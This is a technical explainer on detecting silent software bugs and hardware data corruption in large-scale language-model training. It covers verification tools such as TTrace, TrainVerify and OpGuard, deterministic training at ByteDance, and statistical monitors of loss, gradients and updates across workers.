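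The method works only if layers do not amplify small errors much. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the expected difference in activations after *L* layers grows roughly in proportion to *L* × *ε*. The expected difference in the gradients of layer *l* is at most proportional to *C*^(*L* + 1 − *l*) × *ε*, where *C* measures how much one layer can amplify an error in the backward pass. With 128 layers, the factor for the first layer is about 3.6 if *C* is 1.01, but nearly 200,000 if *C* is 1.1. In experiments with 128 layers, rounding differences stayed at a small multiple of *ε*, so *C* must have been close to 1.

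For 8-bit training, TTrace still uses the *ε* of bfloat16, because the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds the products in a more precise format and stores the results in bfloat16. The measured thresholds remained moderate, but they depend on the training recipe. Some programs use one scaling factor for the whole network, while others, such as DeepSeek-V3's, use one for each tile of 128 by 128 values. A team should therefore measure the thresholds again when it changes the recipe.

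Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested TTrace on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and its companion library TransformerEngine. TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that they reproduced, and a search through combinations of parallelism methods found three new ones. NVIDIA confirmed all three and has fixed two. Eight of the 14 bugs involved wrong calculations, four wrong communication and two missing communication. They included wrongly scaled losses and experts' routing weights that workers never synchronised.

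One of these bugs made the program select the wrong word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The loss took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The errors from this bug were about 100 times *ε*, far above ordinary rounding differences, but they shrank as the data passed through later, correct layers, so the loss changed little.

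Once TTrace detects a difference, it can feed the same inputs to each part of both programs. This prevents errors in one part from spreading to the next, so the part whose outputs still differ contains the bug.

A full-size model rarely fits on one GPU, so TTrace may miss a bug that appears only at full scale. Its theory assumes freshly initialised weights, and a single step tests only one set of inputs. If both programs call the same faulty kernel with the same values, they will produce the same wrong result.

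### TrainVerify: proving that the parallel plan is correct

In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove that a way of splitting a model over many GPUs is correct for every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. They studied three training frameworks and found 79 parallelisation bugs: 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, which generates parallel programs automatically.

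TrainVerify takes two descriptions of a full training step. One is the model as its developers define it for a single device, and the other is the execution plan, which lists every calculation and transfer on every GPU. TrainVerify connects the two using a record of how the framework split each tensor. The plan is correct if copying, adding or joining the pieces of each tensor as that record specifies always gives the original tensor.

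TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and gives the resulting equations to Z3, a program that can prove that an equation always holds or find values for which it doesn't. Suppose two workers compute partial gradients *a* and *b*, and the original model requires *a* + *b* on both workers. If the plan omits the all-reduce, the first worker has only *a*, so Z3 checks whether *a* = *a* + *b* for all values. It finds a counterexample, such as *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, that shows the engineer what is wrong.

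A model with hundreds of billions of weights would produce far too many equations, so TrainVerify cuts the model into stages and checks them in parallel. If each stage gives the right output for every input, the whole model does too. TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, and Lu and colleagues prove that a result for a small matrix of the right form also holds for the large one.

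TrainVerify took 8 hours on a single 32-core machine to check a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours to check one for DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. A smaller plan, for Llama 3 8B on 512 GPUs, took about 12 minutes. These checks use very little compute compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs.

Lu and colleagues recreated 14 real bugs from the three frameworks, and TrainVerify rejected every faulty plan within a minute. They chose bugs of types the method covers, so the result is weak evidence about other types. TrainVerify also found new problems in nnScaler. In one, the plan split a sequence of tokens between GPUs but did not split the table of positions to match. With eight tokens on two GPUs, tokens 5 to 8 would receive positions 1 to 4.

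The proof assumes that the single-device definition is correct, so a plan that reproduces a mistake in that definition will still pass. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing versions of a model written in different frameworks. Lu and colleagues also rewrote 40 operations by hand in symbolic form, and an error in any of them could invalidate a proof.

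TrainVerify also assumes that kernels, communication libraries and GPUs do exactly what the mathematics specifies. It works with exact real numbers, so it cannot detect overflow, underflow or rounding errors. It simplifies the optimizer to a local update of the weights and does not check how the program manages memory buffers. A plan that TrainVerify proves correct for every input can therefore still produce a bad model.

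### What each check needs and misses

| | TrainCheck | TTrace | TrainVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | Rules that held in working programs | A program on one device | The model's mathematical definition |
| What it needs | Similar programs that work, written in Python | A small version of the model and notes on how tensors are split | A framework that exports its plan and the origin of each tensor |
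| When it runs | During training | Before training, for one step | Before training, without running the model |
| Cost | Usually under 2% of step time for 100 rules | 54 seconds for one published bug | Minutes to 9 hours |
| What it misses | Errors that break no rule, compiled code | Bugs that need full scale or rare inputs, faults shared by both programs | Kernels, libraries, hardware, rounding |

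Poolside found a bug in which one worker's optimizer used a factor with a different precision after loading a checkpoint. TrainVerify would miss this bug because it ignores precision, and TTrace would miss it because it runs a single step from fresh weights and does not load a checkpoint. TrainCheck requires replicas to hold equal weights, so it should catch the bug soon after the copies begin to differ.

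None of TrainVerify, TTrace and TrainCheck would reliably have caught the torch.sum bug. TrainVerify assumes that the sum operation itself is correct, TTrace would have needed an input that triggered the fault, and TrainCheck would have detected it only if the wrong result had broken a rule. Kernels and compilers therefore need their own tests, and AI models can now help. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer who has worked at Google and OpenAI, describes using AI models to find compiler bugs that produce wrong code. Days after publication, a newer model had cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth, though Lebar considers that estimate very uncertain.

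The training program needs repeated checks because its software keeps changing. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) reports 46 updates from an outside training library in seven weeks. After each update, engineers run 50 deterministic steps and compare the loss, gradient norm and peak memory with a stored baseline. Any difference blocks the update until they find the cause. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends exact comparison to production runs.

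Requiring an exact match is too strict when engineers deliberately reorder calculations to make training faster. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on having AI agents write a training framework, therefore tests in stages. The new framework must first exactly reproduce the activations, gradients, optimizer states and loss-scaling factors of a trusted run. The agents may reorder sums or merge operations only after it passes this test. From then on, they compare training quality over long runs. This second test is weaker because normal variation between runs could mask a small bug introduced during the speed-up.

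## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

Comparing a suspect chip's results with another chip's can expose a hardware fault only if two healthy chips always produce identical results. In ordinary training they don't, so a difference between two runs is weak evidence of a fault.

Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs that included a defective one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Going from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than the defective GPU did. An engineer who repeated a suspect run on a smaller cluster could therefore mistake a healthy GPU for a defective one, or the reverse.

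Deterministic training removes this ambiguity. It still shuffles the data and makes random choices, but it makes the same ones in every run. If the checkpoint, data and program are the same, healthy GPUs produce results that match bit for bit.

### Why healthy GPUs disagree

Most differences come from the order of addition. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, a paper on faster deterministic attention, illustrate this with the numbers 100,000,000, 0.000001 and −100,000,000. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.000001 changes nothing:

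(100,000,000 + 0.000001) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.000001 = 0.000001

Some GPU kernels let many threads add to a shared total, each as soon as its value is ready. Scatter-add, which adds values to a list of positions in a tensor, often works this way. If two threads add to the same position, small timing differences determine which goes first. Zheng and colleagues got varying results when they repeated scatter-adds on the same inputs, and identical results once they fixed the order.

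The backward pass of attention can also vary between identical runs. A GPU divides the calculation among more than a hundred small processors, and each computes part of the gradient for the same queries. When Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in a gradient value averaged about 0.0005 for the kind of attention that language models use, and was zero in deterministic mode.

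Communication between GPUs also changes the order of addition. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, chooses an all-reduce method based on the network it detects. If four GPUs hold *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one method passes a running total along and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, while another adds in pairs and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). A failed network card or a drop in bandwidth can make NCCL switch methods or change its number of parallel channels. When Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network layouts, the losses differed.

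Changing the number of GPUs has wider effects. The training framework may split the model differently or merge different kernels, as it did between 64 and 128 GPUs. The results can also depend on how many GPUs share each matrix, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes matrix-multiplication and all-reduce kernels that remove this dependence. Many data loaders serve the text in a different order when the number of workers changes.

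### How ByteDance makes training deterministic

Zheng and colleagues describe constraints on the whole training program, which amount to five steps:

1. Fix the random seeds, and record or regenerate every random sequence, including the data order.
2. Turn on the deterministic settings in PyTorch and the GPU libraries.
3. Switch off automatic tuning. Libraries normally pick whichever version of a kernel they expect to be fastest, and two versions may add in different orders.
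4. Lock the all-reduce method and the number of channels, whatever the state of the network. Record the order of messages so that a replay can follow it.
5. Rewrite the kernels that still vary. In mixture-of-experts models, the path of each token depends on the data, so ByteDance's kernels add and scatter the values in a fixed sequence. The program also sends tokens to the experts in a fixed order.

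A seed alone may not be enough for the first step, because a GPU spreads random-number generation over many threads. In *OPEN-1B*, a report on a small model that outsiders can audit step by step, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) compute each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on which thread produces it. They also arrange the training text as one numbered sequence of passages. With eight data-parallel workers, worker 3 takes passages 3, 11, 19 and so on. With 16 workers, it takes 3, 19, 35 and so on. Each step therefore uses the same passages regardless of the number of workers.

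To repeat bit for bit after restarting from a checkpoint, a run must restore the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generators, the position in the data and the counters that set the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues report that NVIDIA's matrix library gives repeatable results only with the same software version and GPU design, so a driver update or a mixed cluster can stop an otherwise careful set-up from repeating exactly.

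ByteDance keeps all these settings on during normal training. If engineers turned them on only after an alarm, the replay would use different kernels and a different communication order from the run that failed. The replay would be repeatable but might not reproduce the failure, because many defective GPUs go wrong only in particular kernels and on particular values. Its weights would also drift from the original ones within a step or two, so engineers could not check the replay against the original run's records.

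### What determinism costs

In ByteDance's production measurements, deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, which is less than the work of one GPU in a 10,000-GPU run. Debugging time fell by 70%, because engineers could replay a few steps and tell a data problem from a software bug or a faulty chip. ByteDance reports only normalized debugging time, without the hours or number of incidents behind it, so the saving is hard to apply to another company. Locking the communication method may also slow training more when a network link fails, since NCCL can no longer adapt.

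Other measured slowdowns are much larger. Qiang and colleagues found that the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, lost up to 37.9% of its speed in deterministic mode. The processors have to add their results in a fixed order, so many of them sit idle until their turn.

A better schedule avoids much of the waiting. Suppose three processors each have to add to blocks A, B and C of the gradient. If all three start with A, two must wait. Qiang and colleagues instead stagger them:

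| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | A | B | C |
| Processor 2 | B | C | A |
| Processor 3 | C | A | B |

No two processors need the same block at once, and each block still receives its additions in a fixed order. Language models need a more elaborate schedule, because each token attends only to earlier ones, so the processors have unequal amounts of work. In a simplified model of the GPU, the best such schedule takes about half as long as the original. On real GPUs, the backward pass ran at most 1.28 times as fast, partly because the processors take time to signal one another and the complex schedule can run out of fast memory. A whole language model layer, forward and backward, ran 2% to 10% faster.

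That gain is hard to reconcile with a total overhead below 0.01%, unless ByteDance measured the overhead after it had adopted faster kernels. This is plausible because ByteDance researchers worked on both papers, but it is a guess. Making the other kernels deterministic adds little overhead. Normalisation and the forward pass of attention usually add within one group of threads, where the order is already fixed. Matrix multiplication varies only if the GPU splits individual sums between groups, which is unnecessary with large training batches because they already keep the GPU busy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model with 1.6 trillion weights, also describes its deterministic kernels as efficient. A team with a standard attention kernel should still measure the overhead on its own model before relying on ByteDance's figure.

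The largest reported slowdowns come from kernels that must give the same result whatever the batch size. A company that serves a model to users may want this because the size of its request batches changes from moment to moment. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that such kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version cut a model's total output by about 61.5%, and that later work brought the reduction down to about 34%. Training uses a fixed batch size, so it doesn't need these kernels.

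Donaghy and colleagues go further and require identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. These chips add numbers in different orders and also round differently. Some compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction, which rounds once, and others multiply and add separately, which rounds twice. Apple GPUs also replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.

On one machine with eight GPUs, their bfloat16 kernels trained about 12 times more slowly than ordinary PyTorch. The 8-bit version they used for the real run was 6.8 times slower on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. Their fixed-order all-reduce took 13% longer than NCCL's on two machines, 59% longer on four and 3.5 times as long on six. It combines machines in pairs, so it needs extra exchanges when the number of machines is not a power of two. An outsider needs this kind of reproducibility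 to verify a finished model on a laptop, but a training team looking for a faulty GPU can compare it with another GPU of the same type.

### OpGuard: finding the first difference between two runs

Once healthy runs repeat exactly, engineers can look for the first operation where two runs differ. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, built OpGuard to do this. In three phases, it compares a suspect run with a reference run that should perform the same calculation.

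OpGuard first runs each program for a few steps to select the points to compare. It traces GPU work back to the lowest-level Python operation that corresponds to a part of the model, such as a normalisation layer or a matrix multiplication. Two programs may use different kernels inside the normalisation layer, but if both are correct, the layer's input and output tensors should be the same in both programs.

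During the main run, OpGuard adds a small kernel before and after each chosen operation. The kernel reduces the whole tensor to a 32-bit fingerprint by combining its bytes with XOR, which sets each output bit to 1 if an odd number of the corresponding input bits are 1. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint. OpGuard stores the fingerprint with the tensor's shape, number format and worker, but not the tensor itself.

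Finally, OpGuard lines up the two logs. Comparing them row by row may not work, because one program may merge two kernels or run them in a different order. OpGuard uses distinctive operations that appear in both logs to divide them into short stretches. Within each stretch, it pairs up, in order, operations with the same name and tensor shape, and leaves extra operations unmatched. It then goes through the pairs until two fingerprints differ and checks that mismatch byte by byte. Engineers see the operation on a timeline, along with its source code and neighbouring operations.

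OpGuard uses much the same settings as ByteDance's deterministic training, but it deliberately doesn't control the timing of threads in custom kernels. A correct kernel should give the same answer whatever the timing, so Zhou and colleagues count any remaining variation as a bug. A special mode handles runs that split their matrices over different numbers of GPUs. It makes every GPU perform the full calculation, which removes differences in the order of addition.

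Exact comparison made a large difference in their tests. With the settings on, OpGuard located the exact faulty operation. When the team removed the settings and ignored differences below 0.00001, OpGuard found the exact operation in 10 of 20 cases. With a tolerance of 0.001, it did so in only seven. TTrace, which compares tensors within a measured tolerance, detected 11 of the 20 bugs and narrowed each to about 46 kernels on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TTrace because it is designed to use a single-GPU reference, which only four of the cases had.

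### What OpGuard found, and at what cost

ByteDance engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures that simpler checks had not explained. Eighteen came from software or configuration and two from faulty hardware. Five of the cases were:

| Symptom | Cause | Time without OpGuard | Time with OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss diverged after about 3,080 steps | Threads in an embedding kernel interfered with each other | 5 days | 15 minutes |
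| Mixture-of-experts model crashed | Faulty chip flipped one bit in a scatter operation | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Loss depended on the type of machine | NCCL added gradients in a different order | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Run diverged after a restart | Program reset the optimizer's step counter to zero | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Tokens went to different experts in two frameworks | The frameworks disagreed on a setting in a counting operation | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

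Zhou and colleagues give times for 11 of the 20 cases, with a median of four days without OpGuard and five minutes with it. The OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent opening the results and confirming the cause. They leave out the time needed to rerun the training, so the actual saving is smaller than the difference between the medians.

The embedding bug occurred in a run on about a thousand GPUs. Under a rare pattern of tokens, two threads interfered with each other and corrupted a few gradient values on one GPU. The loss still matched the reference run's exactly at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers spent five days examining the forward pass, where the symptoms appeared, but the error had occurred in the preceding backward pass. The faulty kernel had been part of PyTorch for seven years.

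In the hardware case, the program crashed with a shape mismatch about 30 operations after the bit flipped. Engineers could follow the wrong values from the first difference to the crash, and spent most of their 30 minutes confirming the fault with stress tests.

OpGuard also worked on eight of ten bug reports from public training software. When first used on a new model or type of chip, it typically raises two to ten harmless alarms, often about unused padding at the end of a tensor. Engineers need two or three minutes to dismiss each one, and a one-line rule prevents it from returning.

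OpGuard's overhead depends on how much it checks. In runs on 8 to 512 chips, checking every operation increased training time by about 80% to 95%. The usual debugging mode, which skips a short list of trusted operations including matrix multiplication, added 25% to 45%. That is acceptable for a replay but too much for a run that lasts months. A third mode checks only the tensors that workers exchange and adds about 1% or less, so it can stay on throughout training. This mode has found 21 machines with silent corruption, all of which had passed the vendor's diagnostics before their jobs began.

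### Where the comparison breaks down

Running the same program twice and comparing the results reveals intermittent hardware faults and threads that interfere with each other, because the error is rarely the same both times. It misses bugs that give the same wrong answer every time. To find those, engineers at ByteDance compared the run with one that used an older version, a different setting or another framework, which works only if the other run doesn't have the same bug.

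Both runs also have to start with the same inputs. In one of the public bugs that OpGuard could not locate precisely, a new software version had prepared the position numbers wrongly before the model received them. The first operation that OpGuard could compare already had wrong inputs, so OpGuard could report only a later effect of the bug.

The fingerprint also misses some errors. XOR gives the same result in any order, so the fingerprint doesn't change if a fault swaps two rows of a tensor. Two identical errors can also cancel out. Two randomly different tensors share a fingerprint about once in four billion comparisons, which is rarely a concern. Engineers who suspect a reordering error can save the full tensors for a small part of the run, though Zhou and colleagues never needed to.

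A replay on fewer machines may leave out the cause of a failure. One failure occurred in a run on 1,024 machines but not when engineers repeated the run on 512, because they had left out the faulty machine.

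## Watching loss, gradients and activations for signs of corruption

A bitwise comparison needs a second run, which normal training usually doesn't have. But every training program already computes a loss, and most compute a gradient norm for clipping. Engineers can monitor both with almost no extra work, and a few other statistics with slightly more.

### NaN tests and sudden jumps

The simplest monitor checks whether the loss and the gradient norm are finite. One check of the norm covers billions of gradient values, because a single NaN makes the norm NaN. The program should check the norm before clipping, because clipping can turn an infinite norm into an ordinary-looking 0. Each worker should also check its own gradients before the all-reduce, because afterwards all workers hold the same NaN and nobody can tell where it started.

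This test misses most real faults. Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected led to visible failure, such as a NaN loss.

Other monitors check for sudden jumps. When one defective GPU disturbed a ByteDance job on about 10,000 GPUs, the loss moved by only a few per cent, while the gradient norm rose several-fold. The gradient norm is often more sensitive than the loss, but it mainly reacts to errors in the backward pass. In the fault-injection tests in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, faults in the forward pass never raised the gradient norm. Some caused a small spike in the loss that disappeared a step later, but healthy training produces such spikes too.

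The largest attention score could also be monitored. It normally changes smoothly from step to step, but faults in one forward kernel pushed it to between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20. The Berlin team considers such a jump a strong sign of corruption, because even an unusually large weight update would not cause one that large. However, the monitor covers only that calculation and is awkward to add. FlashAttention, for example, never stores the full table of scores, so the check would have to run inside the kernel.

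### Setting a threshold from recent history

To recognise a jump, the program has to know how much a value normally varies. It can keep the values from recent steps and raise an alarm when a new one lies too far from their median. Suppose the last 64 losses have a median of 2.10 and a median absolute deviation of 0.01, meaning that half of them lie within 0.01 of the median. Multiplying the deviation by 1.4826 gives 0.015, an estimate of the standard deviation for normally distributed values. With a limit of six standard deviations, the alarm goes off at 2.10 + 6 × 0.015 = 2.19.

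The median is safer than the mean because the history may already contain a spike. If one of the 64 losses was 10, the mean would rise only to 2.22, but the ordinary standard deviation would rise to about 1. The threshold would then be about 8, and the monitor would miss most further spikes until the old one left the window. The median-based threshold would hardly change.

Xia and colleagues never add a rejected step to the history. They also set a minimum threshold from 100 fault-free steps, so that a quiet stretch of training doesn't make the monitor oversensitive. AEGIS doubles its threshold when a value exceeds it and halves it after a quiet period. This works because AEGIS monitors rounding errors, which depend on the size of the activations, and that size changes slowly.

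The thresholds also have to allow for changes during healthy training. The loss falls quickly at first, the size of the updates follows the learning rate, and an unusual batch of text can raise the loss for a step. Restarting on a different number of GPUs or a different network layout shifts the loss slightly. The monitor written by Xia and colleagues does not save its recent window in the checkpoint, so after a restart it reloads the values from its original calibration, which could be weeks old in a long run. It is better to save that window with the model.

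### Why the loss hides most corruption

Extensive corruption can leave the loss nearly unchanged. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of a model's tensor values by 1% or 10%, the loss moved by less than 5%. A threshold tight enough to catch such a small shift could also be triggered by harmless changes, such as a different number of GPUs.

The loss is also a late signal. On a GPU with a real defect, the team found wrong values in the tensors long before the loss changed. Some delay is unavoidable because the program computes the loss in the forward pass, so an error in the backward pass cannot affect it until the next step. A spike in the loss therefore does not show which step went wrong, and a checkpoint saved shortly before the spike may already contain corrupted weights.

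The same study compared several monitors on ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs and on injected faults. He, Hutton and colleagues published one of them in 2023. It derives mathematical limits for the optimizer's running averages and for the moving variances that some normalisation layers keep, and raises an alarm when a value exceeds its limit. The study included Hardware Sentinel, Meta's log-based tool, only in the comparison on the defective GPUs.

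| Monitor | Defective GPUs caught | Injected faults caught | Average delay | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25% (with gradient norm) | 16% | 127 steps | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 25% (with loss) | 17% | 109 steps | 0% |
| Limits on optimizer state | At most 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The limits on the optimizer state catch more corruption because the square of a corrupted gradient stays in the running average *v* for thousands of steps, while the gradient itself lasts for one. The limits are hard to justify for language models, though. The Berlin team objects that gradients can reach extreme values in healthy training, and that the method goes back to earlier steps whenever a value exceeds the limit, even if that value does no harm. Language models also generally use normalisation layers that keep no moving variance,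 so half of the method does not apply to them.

The 25% for loss and gradient norm is probably too high for defective GPUs in general. ByteDance's replay system starts only after something looks wrong, such as a loss spike or a crash, so the GPUs it confirmed are mostly ones whose faults had visible effects. The 16% to 17% for injected faults is closer to the rate in AEGIS, where about one incident in six became visible. The team also tested whether some of the monitors in the table could identify the defective GPU, and none ever did.

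### Measuring the size of the update

The Berlin team built a better monitor on a simple argument. A wrong gradient harms the model only if the optimizer turns it into a large change in the weights, so the monitor should measure that change. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each group of weights, take the changes that the optimizer is about to make and calculate their root mean square (the square root of the average squared change). Call the largest result *R*.
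2. Calculate Δ*R*, the absolute difference between this step's *R* and the previous step's.
3. While the learning rate is still rising at the start of the run, average Δ*R* over the steps. This average, *μ*, is the normal level.
4. Calculate Δ*G*, the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, or zero if the norm fell.
5. Raise an alarm if Δ*R* > *μ* / (*α* √Δ*G*), or if the gradient norm is not finite.

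The constant *α* sets the sensitivity, and a larger *α* produces more alarms. With the team's choice of 0.05, the threshold is 200*μ* if the gradient norm rises by 0.01, 20*μ* if it rises by 1, and 2*μ* if it rises by 100. Weaker evidence from the updates is therefore enough to trigger an alarm when the gradient norm has also jumped. If the norm falls, the threshold becomes infinite and only the test for non-finite values can raise an alarm.

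After an alarm, the program recomputes the step from the same data. In deterministic training, a healthy chip gives the same Δ*R* the second time, which shows the jump was a normal part of training. If the result differs, the program uses the new one.

The team tested this on models of three sizes, trained for 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps. The figures are final losses.

| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults with detection and recomputation | Added time per step |
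|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

Recomputation removed all the damage, but the conditions were favourable. The faults hit the two most sensitive kernels and flipped exponent bit 4 or 5, which produces large errors. The team also switched off the faults during recomputation, whereas a defective GPU may produce the same error again. When Xia and colleagues tried the method on faults spread over both passes, with ten corrupted values at a time, it removed just under 40% of the extra loss.

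The fixed value of *μ* is another weakness. Updates shrink with the learning rate, which falls towards the end of most runs. If it falls to a tenth of its peak, ordinary updates shrink about tenfold, and a jump has to be ten times larger relative to them to trigger an alarm. The experiments could not show this effect because they stopped after 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step schedule, when the learning rate was still at about 98% of its peak. Recalculating *μ* from recent steps would probably solve the problem.

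With *α* at 0.05, there were no false alarms in fault-free training. If that covers all 21 fault-free runs, or 210,000 steps, the true false-alarm rate is probably below one in 70,000 steps. A run of a million steps could still have up to about 14 false alarms.

A team training on many GPUs would have to choose whether to run the test before or after the all-reduce. If each worker tests its own gradients before the all-reduce, an alarm identifies the worker, and the program can repeat the step before the error spreads. But false alarms become more frequent with more workers. If each of 10,000 workers raises a false alarm every million steps, the run has one every 100 steps. Testing after the all-reduce gives one shared decision but does not identify the worker, and averaging may already have diluted the error. The Berlin team used a single GPU and tested neither arrangement.

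### Comparing workers with one another

All these thresholds compare a run with its own past. Wang (2026) calls that an unstable reference in *SCOUT*, a paper on finding faulty workers during training, because the expected values change with the layer, the input, the state of the model and, in mixture-of-experts models, the path each token takes. Other workers doing the same job at the same time are a better reference because any change in the model affects them all.

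Comparing replicas requires enough of them. Llama 3 405B trained with 128 replicas, so each worker had 127 others holding the same slice of the model. One published configuration for a trillion-weight model had only six. With two replicas, it's impossible to tell which is wrong. Each replica also processes different text, so their values never match exactly in normal training, and a monitor can compare only statistics that should be similar.

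Xia and colleagues compare how much the activations grow in each layer. The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual. For each part, a worker calculates the root mean square of the residual before and after the addition and takes the logarithm of their ratio. If the root mean square goes from 10 to 10.5, the growth is ln(1.05), or about 0.05. This adds little computation because the normalisation layers already do most of it.

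Suppose six workers report growths of 0.048, 0.049, 0.050, 0.051, 0.052 and 0.300. The program compares each one with the median of the other five. For the last worker, that median is 0.050, so the deviation is 0.250. For the first worker, the median is 0.051 and the deviation is −0.003. The wrong value barely changes the median used for the healthy workers.

The program then divides each deviation by the normal variation over the last 64 steps, which it estimates from the median absolute deviation as before. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.003, the last worker scores about 83. The program raises an alarm only if the highest score exceeds the threshold and is at least 1.5 times the next highest, so a change that affects several workers equally does not trigger one. It applies the same rule to the relative deviation. After an alarm, it discards the gradients and repeats the step before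 updating the weights.

Normal variation differs greatly between layers. In the first layer, the minimum threshold for the relative deviation was between 21% and 34%. In the later layers that the team monitored, it was between 0.7% and 3.3%. An error in the first layer therefore has to be far larger to stand out, so one threshold for the whole model would not work.

### Sensitivity against false alarms

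Xia and colleagues multiply their thresholds by a coefficient. A larger coefficient makes the monitor less sensitive, which is the opposite of how *α* works in the update-size test. To choose the coefficient, they counted false alarms in 200 fault-free steps and detections among 48 small faults (ten corrupted values each) and 48 large ones (100,000 each).

| Coefficient | Llama 3.2-1B: false alarms | Small faults caught | Large faults caught | Qwen3-0.6B: false alarms | Small faults caught | Large faults caught |
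|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16.5% | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 8.5% | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 0% | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| 2.0 | 0.5% | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 0% | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 0% | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |

For Llama, the most sensitive threshold, 1.0, caught every fault but also flagged one healthy step in six. The team chose 2.5, which caught 17 of the 48 small faults and raised no false alarms. The detection rate at 1.0 may be inflated because the team tested by replaying saved steps with faults added. If some of those steps exceeded 1.0 even without a fault, every replay of them would count as a detection. For Qwen, the sensitive setting raised false alarms and caught no additional faults.

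The right coefficient depends on what happens after an alarm. In longer fault-free tests with a coefficient of 2.5, there was one false alarm in 1,628 steps, which would be about 600 in a million-step run. If the program responds by repeating one step, that adds 0.06% to the training time. If each alarm stops the job or calls an engineer, 600 is far too many.

The monitor misses some faults at every setting. Even when combined with an exact check on queries and keys, it missed as many faults in the attention scores when 100,000 values were wrong as when ten were. The growth of the residual is a poor indicator of whether the model attended to the right tokens.

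The team used six GPUs, and detection might be less sensitive on a larger cluster. The threshold depends on the largest normal deviation in the recent window, which held 320 values for each part of a monitored layer. With 128 workers, the window would hold 8,128 values, and the largest would usually be higher.

### AEGIS's outlier warnings

Lei and colleagues also compare workers, but they use rounding errors instead of activations. AEGIS calculates certain sums in two ways that should agree, and the gap between the results is called the checksum difference. On a healthy GPU, the gap is small but not zero because of rounding. AEGIS normally repeats a calculation if the gap exceeds its threshold, but it misses some faults because it checks only a sample of operations and its threshold changes.

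The outlier warning is a separate test for these cases. At the end of each step, the data-parallel workers share their checksum differences for each operation, and AEGIS finds the 90th percentile. It issues a warning if one worker's difference is far above this, for example a million times larger. A few faulty workers cannot change the 90th percentile much. In a group of 128, about a dozen could report huge values before it changed substantially.

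AEGIS issued 21 such warnings over 35 million GPU-hours, about one a week for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Eleven (52%) proved real, and the share rises to 81% if the GPU that kept triggering warnings for a month was also faulty. Three of the remaining four came during warm-up. AEGIS issued a warning for one machine before confirming corruption on it, so the warnings can give engineers an early reason to test a GPU.

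Raising the threshold early in training would avoid the warm-up alarms, but experiments on real faulty machines suggest that a model is most vulnerable to corruption during that period. Because there are so few alarms, investigating them all is better than raising the threshold.

### Learning the threshold

A team can train a small model to recognise faults instead of choosing thresholds by hand. LLMFT (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) feeds hand-chosen statistics from the training run into a learned fault detector. Such a detector could combine weak signals that no single threshold would catch.

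The evidence so far is not encouraging. Xia and colleagues found that when ten values were corrupted at a time, LLMFT removed only about 2% of the extra loss in Llama and 6% in Qwen, while adding 13.5% and 5.6% to the time per step. They did not retrain the detector for these models, so the test may understate what it can do. But a team would face the same problem with every new model. Real hardware faults are too rare to supply many training examples, so the team would have to retrain the detector on injected faults, which may not resemble real ones.

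### When these monitors are enough

It is debatable whether a detector should catch harmless errors. The Berlin team does not report the usual coverage measures, because many faults disappear during training without visible effect. By that standard, a monitor that catches only harmful updates is adequate. Results from Tyagi and colleagues partly support this, since faults in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on their models' perplexity.

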